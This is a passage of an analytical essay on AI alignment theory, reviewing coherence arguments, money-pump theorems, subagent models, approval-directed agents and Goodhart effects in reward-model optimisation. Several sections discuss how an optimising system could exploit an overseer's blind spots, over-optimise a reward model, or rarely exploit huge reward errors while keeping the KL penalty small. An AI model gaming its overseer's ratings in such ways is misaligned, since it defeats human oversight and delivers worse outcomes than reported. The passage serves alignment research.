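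DragonGod also asks why large trained models aren't strongly coherent if coherence is so natural, and calls for experiments to test whether systems become more coherent with more training. The question is fair, but models that only predict text are weak evidence, as GPT-3 now is for Ngo. DragonGod describes the whole argument as low-confidence speculation.

### Fixing conflicts without becoming a maximiser

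A collection of heuristics can become less wasteful than the file-tidying system in the table. In a comment on *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, cfoster0 predicts that agents made of shards will tend to resolve the conflicts they notice, at least between things they care about a lot, and so become more coherent, with less interference between their shards. But cfoster0 also predicts that they won't want to turn themselves into maximisers of one utility function, because that would go against their existing preferences.

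Suppose the file-tidying system detects that it spends each day restoring files it deleted the night before. It could fix this by adopting one standard for deletions. It would still have no reason to put free space, employees' privacy and the tone of its emails on a single scale for every future decision. Turner similarly describes utility as a measuring stick that helps someone who likes both dogs and diamonds avoid wasting resources that could have got them more of both. The person can use it when planning without having the same utility function in every context.

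DragonGod largely agrees, and asks whether readers would take a pill that turned them into expected utility maximisers, which DragonGod would not. The question is a good test of whether people want this kind of coherence, but it is less useful for machines, which may not share the human attachment to having many separate values.

Other commenters objected that coherence is a matter of degree. One argued that perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real system, so even a superintelligence would look inconsistent to an ideal reasoner, though people would still have to treat it as extremely coherent. On this view, maximisation is one end of a spectrum, and greater capability moves a system towards it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues that there is pressure in this direction. The same commenter added that humans are weak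 evidence of how coherent a machine would become, because they can't rewrite themselves and a machine might.

DragonGod replied that this argument is circular because it assumes that a system with changeable values would want to replace them with a fixed goal. Cfoster0's prediction gives a reason it might not. But fixing one conflict after another could still take a system a long way along the spectrum, and the two sides would then disagree only about whether it stops before the end. That difference might hardly matter to someone competing with the system over resources.

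Another objection was that an agent with changeable values could build a separate maximiser instead of modifying itself. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a competent maximiser, since people can only find capable systems through training. The objector replied that someone could put a trained mind inside a loop that proposes plans, scores each one against a fixed goal and carries out the best. This would be inefficient at first, but it doesn't require anyone to design intelligence by hand. So trained networks could be collections of heuristics and still be parts of a system that maximises something.

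### Whether agency is a natural kind

Some critics think people expect a capable system to have a single goal because they mistake agency for a *natural kind*, a category that reflects real divisions in the world rather than human convenience. Chemical elements are a standard example of a natural kind. The critics think agency is more like the category of weeds, which are just plants that somebody doesn't want. When we call something an agent, we summarise many facts about how it processes information, makes decisions and acts on them. The summary works well for people dealing with other people, but it could mislead us about a machine for which those facts are different.

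On this account, it is a mistake to define a real agent as a utility maximiser and then treat every actual person, animal or AI as an imperfect version of one. Someone who does this will expect more capable systems to get closer to the ideal, but that expectation comes from the definition, not from observing how systems develop. Continuing to describe AI systems as single-minded maximisers also carries a practical risk, because the descriptions will enter the training data and models may learn to behave that way. Turner now takes reward optimisation more seriously for a similar reason.

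Defenders of the concept of agency reply that it doesn't have to include utility maximisation. On a less demanding standard, a category counts as a natural kind if it is useful in science, and agency is useful for explaining any animal that senses its surroundings and moves through them. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to build systems that pursue goals, such as running a company at a profit. These replies support keeping the concept of agency, but they don't show that an agent must have one fixed utility function. The critics' argument doesn't rule out maximisers either, because a particular training process might still produce them even if agency is only a convenient category.

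### What happens between heuristics and agents

Ngo, who pressed Yudkowsky on how much expected utility explains, is also frustrated with shard theory. He thinks it mostly restates what many machine learning researchers already assume, that neural networks are sets of heuristics. He thinks the interesting question is how simple heuristics combine into larger parts that pursue goals more and more consistently, and that shard theory's advocates ignore it because they are so keen to reject the expected utility maximiser.

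Pope and Turner estimate that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a thermostat is. But a critic points out that their account begins with rules like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and negotiate with one another. The account doesn't explain how the rules turned into negotiators, so it still has to explain how heuristics become an agent, now for each shard.

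Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap, but denied that shard theory only restates the usual assumption. He had always taken that assumption to mean a collection of shallow statistical tricks, whereas he and Pope describe interlocking heuristics that gradually build up intelligence. The difference is real, but it makes the gap more serious. If heuristics can combine to form intelligence, they might also combine to form a single goal, and shard theory has no account yet of what would prevent this.

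## Does avoiding exploitation require maximising expected utility?

Coherence arguments imply that only an expected utility maximiser is safe from exploitation. This gives a reason to expect separate drives to combine into a single goal, and shard theory doesn't explain what would stop them. The claim about exploitation relies on several theorems, which prove less than people often suppose.

### Four conditions on preferences

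The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best known of these theorems in the 1940s. It concerns *lotteries*, which give each outcome with a known probability. Below, pX + (1−p)Z is a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. X ≽ Y means the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means it strictly prefers X to Y.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
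|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | The agent can rank any two lotteries, even if only as a tie |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Rankings carry over from one pair to the next |
| Independence | If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z | Adding the same chance of something else to both sides keeps the preference |
| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 | Good enough odds can make any risk acceptable, and bad enough odds can make any gamble unattractive |

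The theorem says that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that

X ≽ Y exactly when E[U(X)] ≥ E[U(Y)]

The axioms also provide a way to find U. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear and a pear to a quince. Set U(apple) = 1 and U(quince) = 0. Now offer the agent a choice between a pear for certain and a gamble that gives either an apple or a quince. By continuity, the agent prefers the gamble if the chance of an apple is high enough, prefers the pear if it is low enough, and is indifferent at some probability in between. If that probability is 70%, then U(pear) = 0.7. Independence lets us replace the pear in any lottery with this 70% gamble, so every lottery over the three fruits reduces to a chance of an apple and otherwise a quince. The agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance of an apple, and that chance is the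 lottery's expected utility.

The theorem doesn't involve trades or losses, so Elliott Thornley, who proposed POST-agency, argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that it isn't a coherence theorem. It shows that an agent that breaks an axiom isn't maximising expected utility, but not that the agent will lose anything. Some people who accept coherence arguments don't rely on this theorem either, because it starts from known probabilities and a real agent has to form its own. A later theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, but it doesn't involve losses either.

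### Pumping money out of an agent

Money-pump arguments are meant to connect avoiding exploitation with maximising expected utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose it will pay one cent to swap its fruit for one it prefers. Starting with an apple, it pays a cent for a quince, another for a pear, and another to get an apple back. It now has the same fruit and three cents less, and a thousand rounds would cost it $30.

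Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that this only works on an agent that doesn't look ahead. An agent that knows which offers are coming can predict that once it has the pear, it will pay for the apple, so accepting the pear would leave it with an apple and three cents less. It would rather have the quince, so it makes the first trade and stops.

He then describes a pump that does work on an agent with foresight. A trader announces three offers to an agent that has an apple, and will leave as soon as it accepts one:

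1. Pay one cent and keep the apple.
2. Swap the apple for a pear.
3. Swap the apple for a quince.

The agent reasons backwards from the third offer, which it would accept because it prefers a quince to an apple. The second offer is therefore a choice between a pear and a quince, and it would take the pear. That makes the first offer a choice between getting a pear and paying one cent for an apple, so it pays the cent. It could have kept the apple for nothing by refusing all three offers.

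The agent pays because it can't rely on itself to refuse later. If it could commit itself to refusing everything, it would keep both the apple and the cent. Gustafsson rejects this solution, assuming that a rational agent considers only the options still open to it, so an earlier plan gives it no reason to refuse a trade it now likes.

His money pump for independence relies on the same assumption. Suppose an agent prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Dividing the probabilities in the first pair by four gives the second pair, so these preferences violate independence.

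Now suppose the agent's 20% chance of $4,000 comes in two stages. It has a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, which then has an 80% chance of paying out. A trader says he will offer the agent a certain $3,000 instead if it reaches the second stage. The agent predicts that it would accept, which would turn its 20% chance of $4,000 into a 25% chance of $3,000. It prefers the original gamble, so it pays the trader a cent not to make the offer, although it could have kept the cent by planning to refuse.

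An updateless agent would make that plan, keep to it and lose nothing. Bales notes researcher Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that the argument for expected utility fails under such a rival decision theory. The usual case for independence assumes that after an observation, an agent stops caring about the possibilities it has ruled out, but an updateless agent still cares about them. This makes it harder to hold both that capable agents will become updateless and that exploitation will force them to satisfy independence.

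Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump against people who violate continuity. Someone violates continuity if, for example, they would never risk sudden death for a second candy bar, however small the risk. They will pay a fixed fee to remove a 10% chance of death, and the same fee to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance. An exploiter can therefore collect the fee in return for almost nothing, but this isn't quite a money pump because the buyer does get a slightly lower risk of death.

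Bales concludes that the usual argument from exploitation fails to justify continuity, and he doubts that advanced AI would have to avoid paying for slight reductions in the chance of a terrible outcome. An AI that gave infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people would pay to make it even slightly less likely. That doesn't make the AI easy to cheat, because if a stranger offered to prevent infinite suffering for £100, it would have to consider whether he was lying and whether the money could do more elsewhere. Theorists can also drop continuity, since some formal models of choice do without it, or adopt it as a simplifying assumption.

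### Consistent beliefs and undominated policies

Two other results do involve losses. *Dutch book* arguments are about beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses 20 cents whatever the weather.

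An agent can be exploited by such a set of bets if and only if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability. A related argument supports the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. But as Thornley points out, these arguments don't restrict the agent's preferences. An agent could follow both the laws and the rule and still be unable to rank two outcomes.

The *complete class theorem* is closer to what the coherence argument needs. Suppose one policy earns 4 if it rains and 1 if it is dry, another earns 1 if it rains and 4 if it is dry, and a cautious policy earns 2 either way. Choosing between the first two by coin toss earns 2.5 on average whether or not it rains, so the cautious policy is *dominated*, meaning that an alternative does better in some circumstances and worse in none.

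No expected utility maximiser would choose the cautious policy either. If the probability of rain is q, the first two policies have expected earnings of 1 + 3q and 4 − 3q, and the larger is always at least 2.5. By the theorem, any policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every circumstance a nonzero chance.

However, the calculation uses a number for how good each result is. According to Thornley, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it gives no reason to expect completeness.

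### Preferences with gaps

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. As POST-agents show, an agent can do neither, even though it still has to do something when it faces the two options. Thornley imagines an owner who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when somebody adds a dollar to the egg. He calls this a *preferential gap*.

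Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. The owner prefers A+ to A and has no preference between B and either of them. No utility function fits these preferences, because the lack of preference would require U(A+) = U(B) = U(A), while the preference for A+ over A requires U(A+) > U(A). Thornley traces the mistaken claim about exploitation to Omohundro's 2007 paper on self-improving AI, which he says overlooks completeness and assumes that preferences without cycles must form a full ranking.

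The owner can lose money because of the gaps in her preferences. Starting with A+, she might swap it for B, since she doesn't prefer A+ to B, and then swap B for A, since she doesn't prefer B to A. She now has the egg without the dollar. One critic of Thornley argued that an exploiter can always do this, because an agent with no preference between two things won't object to swapping them.

But her preferences don't require her to make either swap. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss by forbidding her to choose any option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up A+, she can keep B but must refuse A.

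If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own responses, following this rule never requires her to act against a preference. She gives up A+ only if she can later reach something that isn't worse than A+, such as B. Suppose she then preferred some forbidden option to B. That option is forbidden because it is worse than A+, so by transitivity B would also be worse than A+, which contradicts the reason she gave up A+.

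Gustafsson objects that a rule like this treats a sunk cost as a reason. Once she has B, A+ is gone, and whether she could have kept it shouldn't affect her choice between B and A. He thinks her mistake was the first swap, which a cautious agent would refuse because it could leave her worse off than keeping A+ and couldn't lead to anything she preferred.

He then constructs a pump for cautious agents. Suppose the owner has the egg, and a trader who will leave after she accepts an offer announces the following:

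1. Pay one cent and keep the egg.
2. Pay two cents and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and also pay one cent.

She might accept or refuse the fourth offer. She accepts the third, because refusing could leave her with the album and one cent less, and couldn't get her anything better than the album. The second offer is therefore a choice between the album and an egg that costs two cents, and again she might accept or refuse. Refusing the first offer might cost her two cents and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the egg at a cost of one cent. So she accepts the first offer, and pays one cent to keep an egg that she could have kept for nothing.

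Thornley's rule also defeats this pump. She won't pay a cent for the album if she has already refused it for free, so refusing the third offer is safe. She also won't pay two cents if she has already refused to pay one. She can therefore safely refuse the first offer, and she keeps her money.

For AI, whether a machine would follow the rule matters more than whether the rule is rational. Training that penalises losses could as easily teach a system to remember what it has turned down as to rank every option. Thornley is therefore right that money pumps give little reason to expect complete preferences. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour, but he doesn't develop the point.

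This suspicion is partly right, because the rule makes behaviour look more complete over time. After turning down A+ in favour of B, the owner will never take A instead of B, just as if she ranked B higher. The more options she turns down, the fewer of her gaps affect her later choices. This could be a problem for a POST-agent, whose willingness to shut down depends on its gaps.

Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms depend on completeness, so they fail if completeness fails. This is true of the arguments for transitivity and for independence in the form the theorem needs. But the money pumps against circular preferences, and against preferences that reverse when the same chance of something else is added to both options, don't assume completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore still has a reason to avoid those patterns.

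### Committees and contracts

A system with gaps in its preferences may contain several parts that each maximise something different. In *Why Subagents?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth considers someone with no preference between pepperoni and mushroom pizza. We could give pepperoni a utility of 1 and mushroom 2, but the reverse would fit equally well. Wentworth models the system as a committee. Each member has its own utility function, and the system trades only if every member agrees.

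A committee of two can reproduce the gaps in the example of the egg and the album.

| Outcome | Member 1's utility | Member 2's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 3 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |

Both members approve of swapping egg A for egg A+. Member 1 vetoes any swap of an egg for the album, B, and Member 2 vetoes any swap of the album for an egg. Nobody can therefore move the committee from A+ to B to A, even though it has no single utility function. If capable systems were like this committee, they could avoid exploitation without becoming expected utility maximisers.

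Nate Soares of MIRI disagreed. In his *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, a character based on him says that a system you can't take resources from is agent-like only "with respect to you", because a stronger trader might find a weakness you missed. Soares also argued that a market of utility maximisers would itself become one. John Wentworth and David Lorell develop this argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, where Wentworth says his earlier model went wrong because it let members trade goods but not make contracts.

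Suppose the committee will have A and be offered B half the time, and have B and be offered A+ the other half. If either member can veto a trade, the committee refuses both offers. Member 1's average utility is then (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, and Member 2's is (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If they agree in advance to accept both offers, Member 1 averages (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and Member 2 averages (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. Each member loses 1 in one situation and gains 2 in the other, so both have a reason to agree.

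After signing, the committee swaps A for B and B for A+, just like a single agent that ranks A+ first, B second and A last. Adding the members' utilities gives the same ranking, with totals of 5, 4 and 3. More generally, if the members can agree on any plan, including plans that use chance, then any plan that can't be made better for one member without making it worse for the other maximises some weighted sum of their utilities.

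The contract must include an element of chance when the situations aren't equally likely. If the committee has A 90% of the time, accepting both offers reduces Member 1's average from 1.9 to 1.2, so it won't sign. But if the contract swaps A for B only one time in nine, each member gains 0.1. The committee then behaves like an agent that is indifferent between A and B and prefers A+ to both.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that the argument considers only one way to decide with incomplete preferences, which he calls a "myopic veto rule". A committee that judges each trade separately can miss gains, but an agent with incomplete preferences could instead compare whole plans and reject any that is worse than another. In the example with equal odds, it would reject only the plan to refuse both offers, because accepting both gives the same chance of B and replaces the chance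 of A with a chance of A+. It could follow any of the other three plans without first completing its preferences.

Each of those three plans is one that some expected utility maximiser would choose, so somebody who watched the agent only in this situation couldn't tell it from a maximiser. The difference would show only over several situations, if no single utility function fitted all its choices. So the two sides partly disagree about whether a maximiser needs a fixed ranking or only needs to act each time as though it had one.

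Other readers doubted that the members would reach agreement. Contracts may take considerable resources to make, and economists have shown that two parties who hide how much they value something can fail to make a deal that would benefit both. A member that is certain one of the two situations will never occur may have nothing to gain from a contract. The contracts argument also needs parts that can make and keep agreements, and a shard that works like a thermostat may not be able to do so.

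### A utility function for any behaviour

Even if every capable system did maximise expected utility, this might not tell us what any of them would do. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a simple construction. Take any policy, and for each history h and action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The policy scores 1 at every step and no other policy can do better, so it maximises this utility function. The construction also works for a robot that constantly twitches, and for an agent that always picks an action whose name begins with "A". Neither seems to have a goal, and nobody can exploit either. Shah sees no reason in principle why such an agent couldn't be intelligent, since it might understand how to change the world but never act on this knowledge. He agrees that nobody would build one,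 but says that this is a fact about the people who build AI systems and doesn't follow from a coherence theorem.

We can use the same trick to excuse an agent that pays three cents to get its apple back. Bales notes that an agent's utilities could depend on the time. Perhaps it wanted a quince at the first trade, a pear at the second and an apple at the third, and got what it paid for each time. If we can describe outcomes this finely, no series of trades proves that an agent has lost anything.

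Gustafsson blocks the trick by treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. This restriction is reasonable for judging whether people are rational, but it is less useful for predicting a machine's behaviour, because training could make a machine care about differences that no sensible person would care about.

Ngo thinks the difficulty is worst when an agent makes decisions one after another. Utilities over states of the world can't represent rules that depend on earlier events, but if utilities apply to whole trajectories instead, almost anything the agent does is consistent with some utility function. Ngo prefers to talk about reward, which applies to each step in a sequence.

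*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) avoids the problem by assuming a world without chance in which the agent values only the state at some final time. If the fruit trader prefers having more money at the end, its preferences no longer justify its trades, because it finishes with an apple and three fewer cents when it could have had the apple and kept the cents. But this result depends largely on the restriction to final states, and real agents may care about what happens along the way, as a program does if its utility function rewards following rules.

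Abram Demski has argued that utility theory doesn't need complete states of the world at all. An approach developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker gives values to propositions, such as "the system deletes the file". If two propositions A and B can't both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose deleting the file has a value of 0 if nobody needs it and −500 if somebody does, and 1% of deleted files turn out to be needed. Then "the system deletes the file" has a value of 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−500) = −5. The agent doesn't have to describe the rest of the universe, and it can divide each proposition more finely when it needs to. This makes utility theory more realistic for agents with limited minds. It doesn't solve Shah's problem, because an agent could still give a high value to the proposition that it twitches.

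Defenders of coherence arguments can better answer Shah by saying that they never meant to derive goals from consistency alone. Yudkowsky assumes that the administrator in his hospital example wants to save lives, and only then argues about spending. Evidence about an advanced AI's goals would come from what the AI is useful for and how many different obstacles it can overcome.

Suppose the file-tidying system finds a way to keep files available when a disk fails, when a cable breaks and when somebody renames a folder. A utility function that lists its actions fits this record, but we can't use it to predict how the system will respond to the next obstacle. The system's behaviour also fits the goal of keeping files available, and from that goal we can predict that it will look for a way round a power cut. Once we attribute that goal to the system, we can identify behaviour that would be incoherent.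 If it spends an hour saving one file but won't spend a minute saving ten others like it, it is wasting time that could serve the goal, and we can expect further training to reduce the waste.

This answer makes coherence arguments informative, but much of the information comes from observing the system. Demski formulated the underlying hypothesis as the claim that the behaviour of highly capable agents will tend to fit simple utility functions, and acknowledged that the usual coherence arguments don't establish this. Ngo replied that ordinary talk of goals and beliefs may work as well, and sometimes better. Utility theory makes a commitment such as "never lie" look complicated, although many people have commitments like that.

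Shah does expect an agent to pursue goals most of the time if it contains an explicit utility function and maximises it, because a function that a designer or a machine can write down has to be fairly simple. To apply this argument to a trained network, researchers would need to find such a function inside it.

### How strong the pressure is

AI Impacts defends a weaker claim, that an agent with preferences has some incentive to make them more consistent. Grace, the page's main author, had argued, against Shah, that more consistent agents will also tend to look more goal-directed. She compares an inconsistent agent to a company that rotates through three chief executives with different aims. Even if none of them tries to obstruct the others, the company wastes effort starting and cancelling projects.

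In another of her examples, a creature is willing to trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue balls, in either direction. It could buy a red ball for fifteen blue ones and sell it for ten, losing five each time. If the creature corrects this, it will probably settle on a single rate within the range, such as twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting to ride a dolphin, or to perform one exact sequence of trades for its own sake. So although Shah's twitching robot is coherent, agents that start with ordinary goals are unlikely to become like it by removing their inconsistencies.

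AI Impacts lists conditions that must hold for the incentive to change an agent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if its preferences aren't written down anywhere. The likely losses must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The agent must respond to them by changing its preferences, rather than concluding that a series of good trades must have been good overall, and it must be able to make that change. If any condition fails, the incentive may have no effect, and AI Impacts says it could often be too weak to matter.

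Bales gives reasons to expect that the threat of exploitation puts only weak pressure on agents to be consistent in many cases. Company boards face fierce competition, yet they vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences. On a board of three, for example, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Either such cycles rarely cost companies much, or majority voting has benefits that outweigh the cost. An exploiter also has to know about the inconsistency and control something the agent wants. Many exploiters have easier methods, such as committing fraud or exploiting better information, which work just as well on a consistent agent.

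Making a system consistent takes effort from developers as well as computation. They might save the system more money by using that effort to teach it to understand financial markets. An AI with circular preferences also might not want a consistent successor. If it prefers C to A, it won't want a successor that pays to swap C for A.

Bales therefore expects exploitation to push AI systems only part of the way towards maximising expected utility, and most strongly in situations that they often encounter or where exploitation is a serious risk. A program that trades shares thousands of times a day against rivals looking for its mistakes is under heavy pressure to price shares consistently, and its owners can see the losses and retrain it. The file-tidying system is under much less pressure. If it values an employee's time differently in the morning and the afternoon, it wastes a little of that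 time, perhaps without anyone noticing.

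## Does maximising a proxy over actions lead back to pursuing outcomes?

Even if the threat of exploitation doesn't force a system to have a utility function over outcomes, a system that follows the action rule might still come to behave as though it had one. Like any maximiser, it searches for the action with the highest score, and it predicts the ratings of an overseer who cares about results. It could come to pursue outcomes through its internal calculations, its search for a maximum, the overseer's judgement, or competition with systems trained on results.

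### Choosing what to calculate

The first difficulty, which Christiano raises himself in *Approval directed agents*, is that a system may run a calculation because the result will help it predict the overseer's ratings. It is then using the calculation as a means to an end, so it has an internal goal even though it looks approval-directed from outside. Christiano thought this was probably the most important open question about his proposal: whether builders could avoid such internal goals.

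The answer differs between his two ways of extending the action rule to internal decisions. Under a final-action standard, the system makes each internal decision so as to raise V(*a*), the rating of the action *a* that it finally takes. Under a separate-score standard, each internal decision *i* has its own function Vᵢ, which gives the overseer's rating of each option at that step.

Suppose the file-tidying system needs to free some space and has time for one more calculation. It can check which files have backups, or it can search for unusual ways of freeing space that the overseer would rate highly because she misunderstands them. One of these might be to compress files into a format that nobody can open.

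| Calculation | V of the action it leads to | Vᵢ of the calculation itself |
|---|---|---|
| Check which files have backups | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| Search for actions the overseer misunderstands | 0.95 | 0.1 |

The system searches for her mistakes under the final-action standard, because 0.95 is higher than 0.85, but checks the backups under the separate-score standard. A system that uses separate scores has no reason to look for errors in her ratings, so Christiano thinks an overseer might prefer it to one that maximises her approval.

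But an overseer can't think about billions of internal steps, even hypothetically, unless something predicts her view of each one. Builders would probably use an automatic rule that takes little computation instead. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, works out how a small change to each weight would have changed the final result. *Abstract approval-direction* treats this as a crude version of Vᵢ, because it scores every internal step by its estimated effect on V. If the two calculations in the table were scored this way, they would get 0.85 and 0.95, and the system would search for mistakes. The scores can favour a different choice from V only if they depend on something about the step itself, such as whether its purpose is to find the overseer's blind spots.

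Christiano thinks even the final-action standard is tolerable. He accepts that a system built this way has the same internal organisation as a goal-directed agent, and that its builders may have given it a bad theory of how to pursue a goal. But its actions still have to get good ratings, and the overseer can approve of correcting the theory later. To do real damage, the bad theory would have to cause irreversible trouble while the system was choosing a single action. His best example, which he didn't take very seriously, was extortion within the system. Someone might run many copies of the component that manages the system's memory, reward the copies for forgetting a crucial fact, and so induce the original to forget it too.

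This defends well against errors in the theory of goal pursuit, but not against the case in the bottom row of the table, where a bad action gets a good rating. The safety of the final-action standard therefore depends on how accurately V rates the strangest actions the system can find.

Scoring every step separately would never end, so at some level the system has to rely on fixed code and simple heuristics instead. Christiano thinks the problem returns only if a goal-directed level lies beneath the lowest approval-directed one. A sorting routine isn't goal-directed in this sense, but a large learned component that makes plans in order to predict accurately might be.

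Christiano was more worried that steps the overseer approves of individually might combine into behaviour she would not approve of. He expected this not to happen if the overseer is coherent, but she may not be. She might approve of deleting a file because a backup exists and, in another part of the system, approve of deleting the backup because the file exists. He suspected that approval-directed parts would combine less reliably than goal-directed parts, because parts that share a goal can each check their work against it.

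He also warned that builders could not get approval-directed parts from a blind search for capable programs, because they would have no control over what happened inside the programs they found. Training a large neural network isn't a blind search, but it gives developers little direct control over which calculations the network learns. Separate scores are therefore hardest to apply to the kind of system that developers now build.

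### The best of a thousand actions

Carey's objection was that a search for the highest-scoring action may find a strange one that nobody foresaw. A simple model helps to show when this is a problem. Let

S = T + X

where S is an action's score, T is its true value and X is the error in the score. Suppose T and X are independent, and that both have a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

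If the system considers 1,000 actions, the highest score is about 4.6 on average. Since T and X vary equally, half of that score is error on average, so the chosen action's true value is about 2.3. A system that could see true values would choose an action worth about 3.2.

The system overestimates the value of the action it picks, but it is still right to pick it. An action chosen at random is worth 0 on average. Searching further also helps, since the highest-scoring of a million actions scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. If errors were always like this, extreme actions would be worth less than their scores but still more than ordinary actions.

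The result changes if the errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than exponentially as x grows. Suppose this chance is 1/x² for any x above 1. Among 10,000 actions, the largest error is typically about 100 and the next largest about 70, while the true values almost never exceed 5. The action with the largest error therefore nearly always gets the highest score, whatever its true value. The highest-scoring action has a true value of about 0.03 on average, compared with 2.7 if the errors were normal.

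*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for a system that picks at random among actions scoring above a threshold. If true value has no upper limit, and the errors are independent of it and have thin enough tails, raising the threshold raises the expected true value without limit. If the errors have heavy tails and true values don't, the expected true value falls back to that of a random action as the threshold rises.

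Errors whose tails fall off exponentially lie between these two cases. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that with such errors, searching further helps up to a point, after which the results level off. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), searching remains useful if the true values have a heavier tail than the errors, as they might in a field where a few ideas are worth vastly more than the rest.

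### When bad actions have the largest errors

So far, the size of the error has not depended on how good the action is. An imperfect score can be harmless. In an example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), every score is too high by the same amount, so the ranking is still correct. But if errors vary more for bad actions than for good ones, a long search can select a bad action even when all the errors are normally distributed.

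Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study a system that generates *n* answers to a question and returns the one with the highest score. The result depends on whether the best score among the right answers beats the best score among the wrong ones. If right answers have mean score μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, wrong answers have μ₂ and σ₂, and the wrong answers have a lower mean but a larger spread, the two best scores are roughly equal when

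*n* = exp[ (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²) ]

For example, suppose the scores of right answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. The formula gives about 260. The highest-scoring answer is probably right when there are ten answers of each kind, but probably wrong when there are 10,000 of each. Gui and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations. When the errors varied most among the worst options, the system could do worse than picking at random.

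This is the most worrying version of Carey's objection for an approval-directed agent. An overseer's ratings are likely to be fairly consistent for familiar actions and to vary most for strange actions she can't understand, many of which will be bad.

Tests may also fail to reveal the problem. Gui and colleagues prove that if a system considers 100 actions, a fault affecting only the top 0.01% of scores can change the average result by at most about 1% of the range between the worst and best possible values. If it considers 10,000, the limit is about 63%. So an overseer whose ratings work well for a system that considers 100 actions can't infer that they will work for one that considers a billion.

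### Over-optimised reward models

Developers face a practical version of this problem when they train a *reward model* to predict people's ratings and then train a language model to score highly on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people and trained other reward models to imitate its judgements. As they optimised harder against an imitation, the gold score rose and then fell. This happened both with reinforcement learning and when they picked the highest-scoring of several answers. Larger language models started out better and gained less from optimisation, but they over-optimised by about the same amount.

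Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites it in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it in models rewarded for meeting a written list of criteria. In a medical test, the gold score reached 31.2% after about 240 training steps and was lower by step 600, while the score the model was trained on kept rising to 72%.

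Heavy tails are probably not the usual cause of the decline. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They suspect the decline happens because error and true value are not independent. Training for a high score may activate features of the reward model that people would dislike.

Gui and colleagues checked how common the problem is when a system picks the best of up to 32 answers. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved writing code. In one of them, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was about 17 percentage points less likely to be correct than one picked at random. So the problem is rare in searches of this size but can be severe, and Christiano's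 agent might search far more than 32 options.

Limiting how far a model can move from its original behaviour helps only if it is the right kind of limit. The usual penalty, the *KL divergence*, measures the average change in the model's behaviour, so a model can keep this penalty small while very rarely exploiting an enormous error in its reward. For instance, taking an action with a mistaken reward of a million once in 100,000 times adds 10 to the average reward but barely changes the model's average behaviour.

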